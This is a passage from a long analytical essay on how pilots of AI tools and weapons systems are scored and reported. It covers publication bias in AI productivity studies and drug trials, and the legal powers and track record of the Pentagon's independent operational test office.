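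METR's latest estimate, in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (30 November 2026), comes from a different design. Every participant had AI and eight hours of working time to make the same model-training script run faster. METR randomly gave them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

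Participants could no longer hold back their favourite tasks, and nobody had to work without AI. But the experiment measures how much better one model is than another, not how much faster either makes people than no AI, so the 1.8 is not an update of the 19% slowdown. The task also probably suits an AI model better than most office work does, since a script's running time is easy to measure and to improve by trial and error. For an institution already committed to AI, though, comparing two models may be more useful than comparing AI with no AI.

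### Which failures count

Once a pilot is under way, its staff still have to decide what went wrong. In American weapons testing, a scoring conference decides this, and the program manager's representatives take part.

Suppose a radar must average 50 hours between failures. During 400 hours of testing, it stops ten times. Six of the stoppages are clearly failures, but the other four are debatable. In one, an operator pressed the wrong button. In another, a part broke that the contractor had already planned to replace. If the conference counts all ten, the radar averages 40 hours and fails the test. If it excludes any two of the disputed four, the average rises to 50 and the radar passes. If it excludes all four, the average is about 67.

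A slight bias in the members' decisions is enough to change the odds, even if nobody makes an unreasonable argument about any single stoppage. If the members decide each of the four arguable cases as if by tossing a coin, the radar has a 69% chance of passing. If the program manager's representatives are persuasive enough to raise the chance of each exclusion to 75%, the radar has a 95% chance of passing.

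The National Research Council's panel, which was asked to improve the statistics of weapons testing, warned that better methods would have little or no effect unless someone also dealt with these differing motives. Excluding program staff from the conference would not be ideal, because they often know best why a part failed. The panel had no figures on how often a conference had changed a verdict, so its account shows only how this could happen.

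Excluding data can also make the tool look worse. Analysts at the Department for Business and Trade dropped about a dozen of the 1,424 diary entries from their estimates of time saved, for example because someone had entered minutes where the form asked for hours. Most of the extreme entries were for time saved rather than lost, so removing mistakes among them probably made Copilot look worse. The analysts had agreed on a standard approach to such cases and used it in their evaluations of other AI tools too, which left them less room to decide each case by its effect on the result.

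There are many ways to excuse an AI assistant's errors. If it invents a legal reference, the program's staff can blame the clerk's badly worded request or point out that the vendor has since released a better model. The staff can also say that the error did no harm if the clerk corrected it. Nobody will report an error that the clerk didn't notice, so a scoring conference won't discuss it.

When the Department for Business and Trade asked whether Copilot had ever presented false information as fact, 22% of respondents said yes, 43% said no and most of the others were unsure or did not answer. The analysts could not tell whether the 43% had received accurate answers or had missed the errors. Interviewees who used Copilot only for simple jobs, such as improving the tone of an email, tended to report fewer errors. A pilot that relies on users to report errors will therefore find the fewest where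 people use the tool for the simplest jobs or check its work least carefully.

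## Why published pilots look better than the pilots that were run

Users cannot report errors they don't notice, but an institution can also lose results that its staff measured correctly. If people report favourable results more often than unfavourable ones, the reports together will exaggerate how well a tool works, even if each is accurate. Researchers call this publication bias, and it can arise without dishonesty.

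### A hundred pilots of a useless tool

Suppose 100 offices each run a fair pilot of an AI tool that has no effect on output. The pilots are small, so each estimate has a standard error of 5 percentage points, which means chance alone will typically move it about that far from the true effect. Some offices will find that output rose and others that it fell, but the average of all 100 estimates will be close to zero.

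If offices report only positive estimates, about 50 reports appear, with an average gain of 4 points. If they report only statistically significant gains, just two or three reports appear, with an average gain of almost 12 points. To be significant here, a gain must be at least 9.8 points, or 1.96 standard errors, which is the usual threshold for treating a result as more than chance.

These averages come from the formula for the mean of a truncated normal distribution, which is a bell curve with everything below a cut-off removed. If the estimates have a mean of μ and a standard error of σ, and offices report only those above c, the average reported estimate is

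μ + σ × φ(a) / (1 − Φ(a)), where a = (c − μ) / σ.

Here φ(a) is the height of the standard bell curve at a, and 1 − Φ(a) is the share of the curve that lies above a. For a useless tool μ is 0, so the two cut-offs give

5 × 0.399 / 0.5 ≈ 4.0 and 5 × 0.0584 / 0.025 ≈ 11.7.

If the tool raises output by 2 points, about six of the 100 pilots clear the higher cut-off, and they average 12.0 points. A leader who sees only the average can hardly tell this tool from the useless one. This tool produces twice as many reports, but the leader can learn from that only by knowing how many pilots were run.

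Larger pilots reduce the problem. With 25 times as many participants, the standard error falls to 1 point, and the significant results for a useless tool average only 2.3 points. Reporting even a few of the other results also helps. If the offices with small pilots reported one in ten of their remaining results, there would be about 12 reports, and their average would drop from 11.7 points to about 2.

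### Two complete sets of trials

To measure publication bias directly, researchers need a list of every study, published or not. DellaVigna and Linos (2022), in *RCTs to Scale*, had such a list for nudges, which are small changes to how people receive information or make choices. One example is a postcard from a city encouraging residents to fix up their homes. Two of the largest American "nudge units", teams that test nudges for governments, had kept records of all their trials and shared them.

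The 126 trials that met the researchers' criteria covered 23 million people. On average, a nudge raised the share of people who did what it encouraged by 1.4 percentage points. In a comparable sample of trials from academic journals, the average was 8.7 points.

The academic trials were much smaller. In an earlier version of the paper, DellaVigna and Linos (2020) put the typical number of people receiving each nudge at 484 in the journals and about 10,000 in the nudge units. The journals also contained over four times as many trials whose best result was just significant as trials whose best result just missed significance, an imbalance that did not appear in the nudge units' results.

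In the final version of their paper, DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70% of the gap to selective publication, made worse by small samples. The earlier version suggested that these could explain the whole gap, so the share depends on the statistical model. Most of the rest comes from differences between the nudges. For example, academics more often dealt with people in person, while the nudge units mostly sent letters and emails.

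The published trials may have misled experts too. When DellaVigna and Linos asked people to predict the nudge units' average result, the median guess was 4 points. People who worked on nudges professionally guessed about 2, which was much closer to the actual result. The nudge units had written up only 13% of their trials as papers, so someone who relied on papers would have missed most of this evidence.

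*Publication Bias in the Social Sciences* (Franco, Malhotra and Simonovits, 2014) identified the stage at which results disappear. It followed 221 experiments that a program funded by the US National Science Foundation had run for researchers between 2002 and 2012. Every proposal had been peer-reviewed, and the samples had to be large enough to detect an effect, so poor quality alone does not explain why some of the studies went unpublished.

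About 60% of the experiments with strong results were published, compared with 50% of those with mixed results and 20% of those with null results, where most of the researchers' hypotheses were not supported. Researchers never wrote up 65% of the null results, and this was a bigger obstacle to publication than the journals were. Among the studies they did write up, the result made no significant difference to the chance of publication.

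Franco and colleagues also had detailed emails from 26 researchers who had not written up their null results. Fifteen thought such results had no chance of being published, even if they found them interesting. Nine had turned to other work. The other two later published papers supporting their original hypotheses, using smaller and less representative samples.

A ministry analyst could easily behave like the nine who turned to other work. If a pilot shows that an AI tool makes no difference, and another tool is waiting to be tested, writing up the first pilot can seem like a waste of a week. Protecting the analyst's career would remove the fear of reporting a failure, but it would not give the analyst a reason to spend a week writing it up.

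### Antidepressants that worked better in journals

Drug trials are unusually good for studying publication bias because companies seeking approval for a drug must give the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) the results of all their relevant trials. *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (2008) compared the FDA's files on 74 trials of 12 antidepressants with the published articles about those trials.

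The FDA judged 38 of the trials positive, and 37 of those were published in journals. Of the 36 trials with negative or questionable results, 22 were never published, and 11 were published with a favourable conclusion. As a result, according to the review *Reporting bias in medical research*, 94% of the published trials appeared positive, while the FDA judged only 51% of all the trials positive. The drugs' average effect was 32% larger in the journals than in the FDA's data.

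*The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases on the apparent efficacy* explains that researchers sometimes turned a negative trial into a positive article by leaving out unfavourable outcomes or presenting a secondary outcome as the main one. A pilot of an AI tool gives a manager the same opportunity. If the tool is useless and the pilot measures ten independent outcomes, there is a 22% chance that at least one shows a statistically significant gain (1 − 0.975¹⁰). The manager can then write an accurate report about that outcome alone.

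Reporting has improved since then. Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) updated the 2008 study by examining 30 trials of four newer antidepressants. Journals accurately reported all 15 positive trials and seven of the 15 negative ones. For the older drugs, they had accurately reported only about one negative trial in ten. Journals also exaggerated the average effect half as much as before, though the newer drugs still looked about a fifth more effective in journals than in the FDA's files.

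New rules on registering trials and reporting results may explain part of this improvement. The newer trials were also about three times as large, so their results were less likely to be flukes. With only four new drugs, the two explanations are hard to separate. Readers could still miss a lot. Both successful trials of vilazodone, one of the four drugs, appeared in journals, but Turner and colleagues could not find an article on any of the five trials that the FDA judged negative.

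### What Congress did not hear in 1984

Results can also disappear when officials summarise a long test report. A 1971 law required the Pentagon to report operational test results to Congress each year, which it did in short documents called Congressional Data Sheets. GAO's *Production Of Some Major Weapon Systems Began With Only Limited Operational Test* (1985) checked the sheets on eight weapons, including the Sergeant York, against test reports and other records. For all eight, officials had omitted important information or portrayed it inaccurately.

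The Air Force described some launches of a new cruise missile as partial successes even though the missiles crashed. The project office called a launch a partial success if it met any of its many objectives. Strategic Air Command, the part of the Air Force that would have to use the missile, considered the same launches failures.

Navy testers concluded that the Aegis cruiser and its weapon system were potentially effective, but that the Navy had not fully resolved problems found in 1981. Congress received only the favourable part of this conclusion. The sheet Congress received on the Tomahawk missile also did not mention that the Navy had twice suspended the missile's operational testing because of problems.

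In the Navy and the Air Force, test agencies independent of the developers, rather than program managers, wrote the first drafts, and GAO found that most of the omissions were already there. Senior officials then left the drafts largely unchanged. One official said the Air Force had left out some test information because the weapon had passed its major milestones and was already in production. The Air Force left out information about a staffing problem because it planned to solve the problem.

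GAO thought vague instructions might be partly responsible, since nobody had told the authors specifically what to include. An author with little space may describe a weapon's potential and leave out a fault that engineers expect to fix, without meaning to deceive anyone. The auditors had selected the eight weapons, so their findings don't establish how common the problem was. Five years earlier, GAO had praised how well the Pentagon reported testers' conclusions, which suggests that good reporting can lapse.

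### Whether studies of AI have the same problem

Nobody has a complete list of studies on AI and productivity, so researchers look for indirect signs of missing ones. A small study needs a large estimate to reach statistical significance. If insignificant results go unpublished, the small studies that remain will show larger effects than the big ones.

*The Impact of Generative AI on Productivity* (Coupé and Wu, 2025) found some evidence of publication bias in 45 studies. Before any correction, AI raised productivity on a task by about 17% on average. One common correction, which estimates what a perfectly precise study would find, reduced the gain to 7.4%. A second, which assumes that the bias grows with the square of the standard error, left the gain at 17%.

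Coupé and Wu prefer the second result because researchers traditionally use the second method once the first has detected a real effect. They conclude that there is little evidence of major bias. But the version that gives 7.4% fits the data better by the measure they use to choose between other models. This is a reason to take the lower figure seriously, though it doesn't settle the matter.

Twenty of the studies give a percentage gain in their abstracts, and those gains average about 33%, roughly twice the overall estimate. This is also a kind of selection, and it affects anyone who reads only the abstracts or copies each study's headline figure into a slide.

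The pattern can have an innocent explanation. Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues (2026), in *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning*, found clear signs of it in 14 studies of programmers. But when they applied trim and fill, which estimates how many unfavourable studies are missing and adds substitutes for them, the method added none.

Maier and colleagues suggest that the effects may really differ between studies. AI improved programmers' productivity by 0.73 standard deviations in laboratory experiments, but only by 0.19 in companies and 0.01 in open-source projects, and the last two figures were too uncertain to distinguish from zero. If laboratory experiments also tend to be smaller, small studies will report larger effects even if every result is published. Under either explanation, a company that uses the overall average to predict its own gain from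 tools like those in the studies will probably expect too much. Current tools are much better, so the same prediction could be too low for them.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, found a similar result in 420 papers on people working with AI. There were signs that small studies reported larger benefits, but trim and fill again added no studies, which they warn cannot fully rule out bias. They included only articles from peer-reviewed publications, so an unpublished company pilot could not have entered their analysis.

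Reviews of AI's other effects disagree about publication bias. *Effect of Artificial Intelligence on Learning*, which covers 1,840 estimates from 67 earlier meta-analyses, reports severe bias. Correcting for it cut the average benefit to students by about two thirds. *LLAMA LIMA* (2026), a review limited to learning mathematics, found weak evidence against such bias. *Assessing the impact of AI on the labor market* found no sign of it in 371 estimates of outcomes such as wages, employment and productivity.

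Publication bias probably exaggerates some of the published benefits of AI, but by how much is very uncertain. The problem may well be worse for pilots inside institutions, because a company that drops a tool usually gains nothing by telling its competitors, while an academic can gain from publishing even a disappointing result.

### A tool that the government dropped without a record

Some government agencies don't systematically collect lessons from their AI purchases, even though they should find it easier than companies to share their failures because they don't compete for customers. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (April 2026) examined 13 AI purchases by the departments of Defense, Homeland Security and Veterans Affairs and by the General Services Administration, which does much of the government's buying. None of the four systematically collected lessons, even from purchases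 it had discontinued. Officials said that their agencies' policies did not require them to.

In January 2023, the Department of Veterans Affairs retired SoKAT, an AI tool that supported its work on suicide prevention, because officials had decided that it did not improve on existing tools enough to justify the extra cost. This looks like a good decision. But they did not document what they had learned, even though the department had several other AI purchases for the same purpose. The next team could learn from the result only if it happened to know someone on the first.

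Staff at the Federal Emergency Management Agency found that a system for assessing disaster damage from aerial images struggled to tell different types of dwelling apart. They told the vendor but did not document the problem. The agency then chose to keep using that vendor for another 12 months, so colleagues elsewhere could have relied on the system without knowing about its weakness. The agency had retired the system by February 2026.

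Agencies that keep poor records lose track of successes as well as failures. GAO also found useful practices that other agencies could have copied, such as giving small contracts to several vendors and testing their products before making a larger purchase. But the vendor will still advertise a success, and the sponsor will mention it in speeches. The staff involved may be the only people who remember a failure.

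The auditors chose the 13 cases for variety, so we can't infer from them how often agencies lose a bad result. Under government-wide guidance from April 2025, agencies were already supposed to use a common online repository to share what they learned about buying AI. All four agencies accepted GAO's recommendation to start collecting lessons systematically, and Homeland Security planned to update its guidance by July 2026.

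### Do 95% of AI pilots fail?

The published studies mostly report gains, but the best-known statistic about company pilots suggests that nearly all of them fail. It comes from *The GenAI Divide* (2025), a report by Project NANDA at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). In August 2025, Fortune described the report's main finding as a 95% failure rate for generative AI pilots at companies, and many others repeated the figure.

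The researchers interviewed people from 52 organisations, surveyed 153 senior leaders at industry conferences, and reviewed more than 300 publicly announced AI projects. None of these is a random sample of company pilots. People who attend conferences about AI may be unusually enthusiastic or looking for help with a failing project, and companies choose which projects to announce. The researchers described their figures as directionally accurate and said they relied on individual interviews instead of official company data.

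The 95% figure also depends on an unusual denominator. The researchers estimated that 60% of organisations had looked into AI tools built for a specific task, 20% had reached a pilot and 5% had put them into successful use. The 95% is therefore the share of all organisations that had not succeeded, and most of those had never run a pilot. One in four organisations that ran a pilot succeeded (5 / 20), a failure rate of 75%. Many more organisations, about 40%, reported that they had deployed general chatbots such as ChatGPT.

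A pilot counted as a success only if it had a marked and lasting effect on productivity or profit, and the researchers looked for financial returns six months after the pilot. A tool that saved every employee 20 minutes a day could easily fail this demanding standard if the company had not measured what employees did with the time. Many of these companies may not have known whether the tool worked, though someone who reads that a pilot failed will probably assume that it didn't.

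Project NANDA, which also develops infrastructure for AI agents, attributed many failures in its report to tools that could not remember or learn from feedback, a problem that better agents might solve. The finding could still be right, but Project NANDA has the same kind of interest in it that would make a reader cautious about a vendor's success story.

News coverage can select for bad results just as institutions select for good ones. Companies often announce successful AI projects, so a finding that almost all AI projects fail is surprising and makes a better headline. Suppose 20 surveys estimate the failure rate of AI pilots, the true rate is 50%, and each survey has a standard error of 10 points. The highest of the 20 estimates will be about 69% on average. If newspapers cover only that one, their readers will believe that more than two thirds of pilots fail, even though every survey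 was done properly.

These opposite biases don't cancel out. Vendors' success stories and alarming headlines both cover unusual results, so someone who reads both still doesn't know what happened in an ordinary pilot.

### The missing denominator

Nobody can calculate how often pilots fail, or how many failures go unreported, without knowing how many pilots began. Turner and colleagues could count the missing trials because the FDA had records of them all, and DellaVigna and Linos could because the nudge units had kept records. No comparable register covers AI pilots in companies or governments, so nobody can say whether the unreported pilots are mostly failures or mostly minor successes that staff were too busy to write up.

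Statistical corrections cannot fully replace such a list. Suppose a minister receives 20 reports with an average gain of 12 points, each from a pilot with a standard error of 5 points. The reports could cover all 20 pilots of a tool that raises output by 12 points, or only the significant gains from about 800 pilots of a tool that does nothing. A statistician with all 20 estimates might notice that in the second case most of them lie just above 9.8, the cutoff for significance, but a minister who receives only the average cannot tell the two cases apart.

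## How independent operational testing works, and its record

Like the FDA with drug trials, DOT&E is entitled to see bad results as well as good ones. The armed services must send it the results of every operational test, and they cannot begin testing a major system until DOT&E has approved the plan.

### From the 1960s to the law of 1983

In the 1960s each service planned, ran and judged its own tests. According to the National Research Council, testers often worked for the organisations developing the new systems. These testers changed posts frequently, had too little money, and had several layers of officials between them and the head of their service.

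President Nixon's Blue Ribbon Defense Panel, which reported in July 1970, gave operational testing a prominent place in its review of the Pentagon (Defense AT&L, 2014). For the panel's *Staff Report on Operational Test and Evaluation* (1970), its researchers consulted more than 60 people with experience of such testing. They concluded that testing worked best when testers were independent of both developers and users and reported directly to the head of their service, but that "considerable forces within the Services" resisted this. They also found that officials increasingly treated proof that a system met its technical specification as proof that it would work in combat.

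The economist George Stigler, who later won a Nobel prize, added his own recommendations to the panel's report. He wrote that expensive weapons might save the country or be its "downfall", and that nobody knew which because operational testing was "almost non-existent" (Acquisition Talk's *4 recommendations from George Stigler on weapons acquisition* (2019)).

In 1971, the deputy secretary of defense told each service to give operational testing to a command independent of the developers. Congress began requiring annual test reports the same year. The panel's researchers had also wanted a testing group above the services, with its own budget, but Congress did not create one until 1983. By then, according to GAO's *Test and Evaluation* (1997), conflicts of interest were reportedly leading to inadequate tests and to new weapons that performed poorly in the field.

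DOT&E's oversight was weak at first. In 1987 GAO found that its staff had watched too few tests in person and had often copied their supposedly independent assessments word for word from the services' reports. DOT&E officials accepted the findings and blamed a shortage of staff. By 1998, the National Research Council judged that DOT&E relied much less on the services' reports.

### What the law requires

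The Director's powers come mainly from two sections of federal law. Section 139 of title 10 establishes the office, and PolicyRisk's *§139 Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* reproduces that section with its amendments. Section 4171, in the U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces*, governs the tests.

Before a major program can start operational testing, the Director must approve its test plan in writing, including the funding. This makes it harder for a program manager to design a test that the system cannot fail. The Director also decides how many copies of the system the service must buy for testing, so a manager cannot buy too few for the test to reveal anything. A contractor that helped develop the system may not help decide what data to collect or how to judge the system's performance.

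The Director can send observers to the test, who may notice if the testers depart from the plan. The contractor's employees are not allowed to take part, because they could keep a fragile system running when ordinary soldiers could not. But if they will maintain the system in combat, they may also maintain it in the test, since leaving them out would make the test less realistic.

The Director can see any departmental records or data the office needs. Program staff therefore cannot lawfully show the Director only a favourable summary, or present developmental data as operational data, as happened with the Sergeant York. The duty to report every operational test to DOT&E also preserves results that nobody would otherwise write up.

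After the test, the Director must give an opinion on whether the test was adequate and whether the results confirm that the system is effective and suitable for combat. An effective system accomplishes its mission, and a suitable one is reliable, safe and maintainable enough to use in the field. Because the Director must judge the test separately from the system, a program cannot present a good score on an easy test as success.

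Congress must receive the same report as the secretary of defense. The secretary can attach comments but cannot change the text. This rule guards against omissions like those GAO found in the Congressional Data Sheets.

A major weapon may not go beyond low-rate initial production (the small first batches) until initial operational testing is complete and the congressional committees have the Director's report. An assessment based only on computer models, simulations or documents does not count as a test. The restriction on production limits how much the Pentagon can spend on a weapon before learning whether it works. But the Pentagon can still buy the first batches before this testing is complete, and GAO has seen many systems enter low-rate production after too little testing.

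The Director and the office's staff are independent of every official responsible for buying weapons. The Director may also give views to the secretary and deputy secretary without anyone's approval, so a superior cannot keep criticism from reaching them. The law used to go further and required the Director to report directly to the secretary "personally". Congress deleted that requirement in 1993 and added the current right to give views without approval a year later.

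### What the law leaves out

DOT&E has no veto. The Pentagon must wait for the Director's report before it starts full production, but the report need not be favourable. Three of the 13 systems in GAO's 1997 study went into full production even though DOT&E had not found them to be both effective and suitable.

DOT&E judged the M1A2 tank unreliable and unsafe because its turret moved without a command, its hot surfaces burned people, and its machine gun could fire by accident. But the Army's testers considered it suitable, and the Pentagon approved production. The turret problem came back in another test in 1995. After more design changes, testers found in 1996 that the Army had dealt with the safety problems.

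Approving the tank may still have been reasonable, since a commander may need an imperfect weapon now more than a better one later. The law does a lot to ensure that a test can come out negative and that decision-makers receive the result unaltered. But it can only make them wait for the result, and they can still ignore it.

The President can also remove the Director at any time. The law requires the President to tell both houses of Congress why, which may make a removal embarrassing but doesn't prevent it.

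Programs pay for their own tests, so every additional test takes money from the manager's budget. The National Research Council therefore suggested giving the Director access to a reserve fund. DOT&E's authority also becomes less clear once full production begins. The services told GAO in 1997 that DOT&E could not insist on further tests, even to check that a program had fixed the faults DOT&E had found.

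### Whether the law covers a chatbot

The production rule covers only weapon systems that are part of major programs. In 1997 a program was major if the Pentagon expected it to need more than $355 million for development and testing, or more than $2.135 billion for purchases, in 1996 dollars. GenAI.mil is not a weapon, so the rule almost certainly doesn't apply to it. Even if it did, it would have little effect, because a website can reach three million people without going through a production stage.

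The requirements for an approved plan and a report apply more widely, because the Director can designate other acquisition programs as major. But the law defines an operational test as a field test, under realistic combat conditions, of whether typical military users can use the equipment in combat. AI software in a battlefield network such as NGC2 seems to fit this definition. A chatbot that drafts reports to Congress does not, although the same chatbot might if officers used it to plan an attack. It is also unclear whether a subscription to a commercial chatbot counts as an acquisition program.

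DOT&E has overseen software before. GAO's *DOD Operational Testing* (2015) describes an Army database that matched fingerprints and other biometric data to identify threats to American forces. The original system was a rapid response to an urgent need, so nobody had planned or budgeted for operational testing. After the Army failed several times to deploy an upgrade, two military commands asked DOT&E to oversee its testing. The Army found some money for the tests, completed them in 2014 and deployed the upgrade. Program officials credited DOT&E with helping them meet their schedule.

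If the department puts a designated program into use before the production decision, the Director must report on the program as soon as practicable. This rule suits software better than the production rule does, but users may already have the system when the report arrives.

The Pentagon's instruction on operational testing is broader than the law. It covers services as well as systems, and requires repeated testing for programs that use the department's special procedure for buying software, according to GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025). But the instruction is a policy, and under the January 2026 AI strategy a board can waive requirements not set by statute. In 2023, DOT&E acknowledged that testers needed updated guidance for systems that use AI.

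### What oversight changed in 13 programs

For its 1997 study, GAO interviewed 12 DOT&E officials and 27 service testers who had worked on the 13 systems, and checked their accounts against documents where possible. It found that DOT&E's pressure or support had led to more testing in eight programs, more realistic testing in nine, and better data collection or analysis in seven.

The Javelin is an anti-tank missile that soldiers carry. DOT&E required troops to carry it a realistic distance before firing it, and some missiles then failed to leave their launch tubes. The cause was a badly designed restraining pin and wiring harness, which the Army replaced. Missiles taken straight from storage to a firing range might have worked perfectly.

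For the Longbow Apache, a new version of an attack helicopter, DOT&E insisted that a company flying the old version take part in the same exercises. The new version scored 300 kills with no friendly-fire incidents, while the old one scored 75 kills with 34 friendly-fire incidents. The new version was also about eight times more survivable. The comparison gave the Army much stronger evidence for its helicopter.

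Other tests found limits that a service had been willing to look for later. The Air Force thought it didn't need to test a large parachute drop from its C-17 transport plane before the production decision. DOT&E insisted on the test, which confirmed that turbulence behind planes flying in close formation could make parachutes collapse.

In five programs DOT&E reached a different conclusion from the service, often a less favourable one. One of these was Joint STARS, an aircraft whose radar tracks targets on the ground. When terrain blocked the radar's view, the Air Force described the result as "nothing significant to report". DOT&E objected that the radar could not see anything. It also found that the aircraft had met only 18 of 71 performance criteria and that the other 53 needed more testing.

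Service testers told GAO that they found it easier to take unpopular positions when DOT&E separately supported them. An outside office may therefore help people inside an institution report bad results, even if they still depend on the institution for promotion.

These cases don't show what would have happened without DOT&E. GAO chose 13 of the 219 systems under DOT&E's oversight, selecting only from those that DOT&E and the services' testers agreed the office had influenced. GAO could have found the same 13 even if DOT&E had made no difference to the rest.

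It is also hard to know what difference DOT&E made in a particular case. The Army's own test agency wanted the extra Javelin test too, and DOT&E supported the agency against the program manager. Without DOT&E, the agency might still have won the argument, or it might have run the test without making soldiers carry the missiles first. The fault might also have appeared in operational tests the Army had planned for 1998, but by then the missile would have been in full production for over a year.

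Auditors may be unable to see some of DOT&E's influence. If managers fix faults because they know DOT&E will look for them, there may be no dispute or failed test to study. GAO could not measure this deterrent effect and did not try to judge whether the extra tests were worth their cost.

A comparison group would help, but all major programs come under DOT&E's oversight, and the Director chooses which smaller ones to add. If the Director tends to add troubled programs, the programs under oversight could look worse than the rest even if oversight improves them.

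### Forty-two disputes

For a 2015 study, GAO asked military officials which of the 454 programs that DOT&E had overseen in the previous five fiscal years had been through a significant dispute with it. They named 42, or about 9%. GAO then examined ten of the most serious disputes and found that DOT&E had valid concerns in all ten. Most had ended, or seemed likely to end, in DOT&E's favour.

Three of the ten had large effects on cost or schedule:

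| Program | What DOT&E wanted | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Navy destroyer | An unmanned ship to test defences against missiles too dangerous to fire at a crewed one | $320–470 million, of which the Navy might recover about $230 million |
| F-35 fighter | Better test facilities to imitate current enemy threats | About $491 million, from outside the F-35 budget |
| Ford-class aircraft carrier | An underwater explosion near the first ship before it deployed | A delay of one to six months |

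The F-35 spending would also help test other systems. For the carrier, the Navy had first proposed waiting for the second ship, which would have delayed the test by five to seven years.

The effects in the other seven cases were smaller. The Marine Corps reported about a year of delays and $2 million in extra costs for a new combat helmet. It attributed part of this to DOT&E's test rules, but the helmet had also failed a test after a change in manufacturing.

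In 2011 DOT&E reviewed 78 programs and estimated that operational testing added about 1% to their total cost. DOT&E has an interest in a low figure, but an assessment ordered by the Pentagon's head of acquisition that year also found no significant evidence that testers typically added unplanned costs or delays. Even 1% can be hard for a manager to cover, because most of the cost comes late in a program, when less development money is left.

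The services had good reason to mention their grievances, so the list probably omits few serious disputes. But the number of disputes is a poor measure of what oversight costs. A manager who expects to lose an argument may agree to an expensive test without objecting, and a lenient DOT&E would also have had few disputes. GAO had also taken a side before, when it opposed a Pentagon proposal to reduce DOT&E's powers in 1994. It warned that its findings from the ten cases could not be generalised to other programs.

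### Final exams, delays and old requirements

The National Research Council's panel supported an independent DOT&E but objected to treating the operational test as a final exam. By then, the design is fixed and faults are expensive to repair. The Pentagon almost never cancels a system that fails, so the test mainly produces a list of repairs that engineers could have used years earlier. Treating the test as an exam also encourages program staff to see testers as opponents. GAO found in 1997 that program staff generally regarded testing as a burden imposed by outsiders rather than a way to reduce risk.

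The panel also doubted that a single test could give a firm verdict on an expensive weapon. Suppose a missile should come within lethal range of its target 80% of the time, and testers want to estimate the true rate to within 5 percentage points with 90% confidence. The number of missiles they must fire is

n = z² × p × (1 − p) / e² = 1.645² × 0.8 × 0.2 / 0.05² ≈ 174,

where z is the value for 90% confidence, p the expected success rate and e the margin of error. If the military plans to buy only 1,000 missiles, a correction for the small total reduces this to 148, but that is still about 15% of the stock. This objection is weaker for AI software, which survives being tested, although it takes time to check 174 answers or watch clerks handle 174 cases.

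The panel wanted testers to gather information throughout development by running small early tests under realistic conditions and keeping the results of every test. It also suggested that Congress let contractors help plan tests and interpret the results, though not run them. Contractors, like program staff at a scoring conference, have useful knowledge and a stake in the result.

Another criticism is that testing delays weapons that soldiers need. GAO found in 2025 that major programs expected to take about 12 years on average to deliver a first usable version, and that they often attributed delays to problems discovered in testing. GAO says the tests reveal that the plans were unrealistic from the start. The Pentagon's research office and the Navy agreed that testing was not to blame, and complained that a draft of GAO's report had suggested it was. But in November 2025 the defense secretary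 ordered the department to reduce test oversight as part of a plan to field weapons faster.

Whether a test is worth the money and delay depends on what it might find. Suppose a test costs 100 million, and a serious fault would cost 200 million to repair before full production but 1 billion afterwards. The test pays for itself if it has more than a 12.5% chance of finding such a fault (100 / 800). If waiting for the result costs another 300 million, the chance must be above 50%. In a war, delay could easily do enough harm to justify skipping the test.

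Critics also say that DOT&E holds systems to the wrong requirements. A requirement may be ten years old by the time of the test, and the enemy may have better weapons by then. The Army made this complaint about the Sergeant York. The Blue Ribbon panel's researchers thought testers should test systems under the conditions in which they would most likely be used, even if the developers had been working to different ones.

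But a program can also lower its requirements to avoid failing. In 2011 DOT&E pointed out that a new version of the Army's Paladin howitzer would not protect its crew against the threats it was supposed to face. The Army changed its plans to have the howitzer travel only on cleared routes. DOT&E cited recent combat experience to show that this was not enough, and the Pentagon's head of acquisition ordered the Army to develop extra underside armour. The first five sets would cost an estimated $1.6 million.

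A dispute over the Navy's P-8A patrol aircraft is harder to judge. About a month before the aircraft's operational test, the Navy postponed testing its ability to search wide areas for submarines, because a better search system was on its way. DOT&E acknowledged this but still reported that the aircraft could not carry out all the submarine-hunting tasks in the original plan. The Navy thought it unfair to criticise the aircraft for lacking something the Navy had deliberately postponed. But wide-area search was a main reason for buying the aircraft, so Congress needed to know that it was missing.

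### Whether early involvement compromises testers

Testers can prevent some of these arguments by checking requirements before development starts. In 2013 the Air Force was about to invite bids for a long-range radar that would have to run for an average of 720 hours between critical failures. DOT&E warned that nobody had adequately justified this figure and that the radar might never achieve it. The Air Force delayed the invitation and lowered the requirement to 495 hours, which still met its target for how often the radar had to be available.

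GAO recommended in 2025 that testers help develop each program's acquisition strategy, the overall plan for designing and buying a system. It also recommended repeated tests during development and regular feedback from users. Officials in nearly half of the eight programs GAO reviewed said they had not asked testers for advice on the strategy. Leaving testers out can cause delays later. Air Force testers, for example, rely on program officials to get models and data from contractors, which in some cases took an extra year of negotiation.

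Testers who stay separate from developers can also cause delays. Officials at the Air Force Test Center told GAO that staff had typically not shared findings until the final report was signed, so developers learned of faults later than necessary.

The Pentagon fully accepted seven of GAO's 13 recommendations and partly accepted five. It rejected one, which called for formal agreements on user feedback in the Navy's test plans, because the Navy thought its existing policy was sufficient.

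Testers who work closely with a program may find it harder to judge. Since 1995 DOT&E staff have sat on program managers' working teams, which try to resolve problems early by consensus. One DOT&E staff member told GAO of being the only dissenter in a meeting of 30 people. A program can last for years, and it must be tiring to keep disagreeing with the same colleagues. The Pentagon's inspector general recommended that DOT&E's representatives have no vote on these teams, so that they would not share responsibility for the teams' decisions.

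Testers may also become attached to choices they helped make and go easier on them, as Staw's students did with the divisions they had chosen, though nobody seems to have studied this in testers. For example, if the Air Force's radar runs for 495 hours between failures but soldiers find this inadequate, DOT&E will have to criticise a figure it helped bring about.

The disagreements in GAO's 1997 study are some of the best evidence available. DOT&E and the services' testers often judged the same test data, and the services' testers tended to be more favourable. They were also closer to the programs, so this is what we would expect if closeness makes testers more lenient. But GAO did not choose its cases at random, and DOT&E may have been too harsh. DOT&E doesn't pay for extra tests or delays, but approving a bad weapon could damage its reputation.

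Testers can give some early advice without becoming responsible for the design. They can say whether a requirement is measurable, which data the contract should require and what result will count as a failure. If they put this in writing before the test, it will be harder for either side to change the standard afterwards. Other staff can then write the final assessment.

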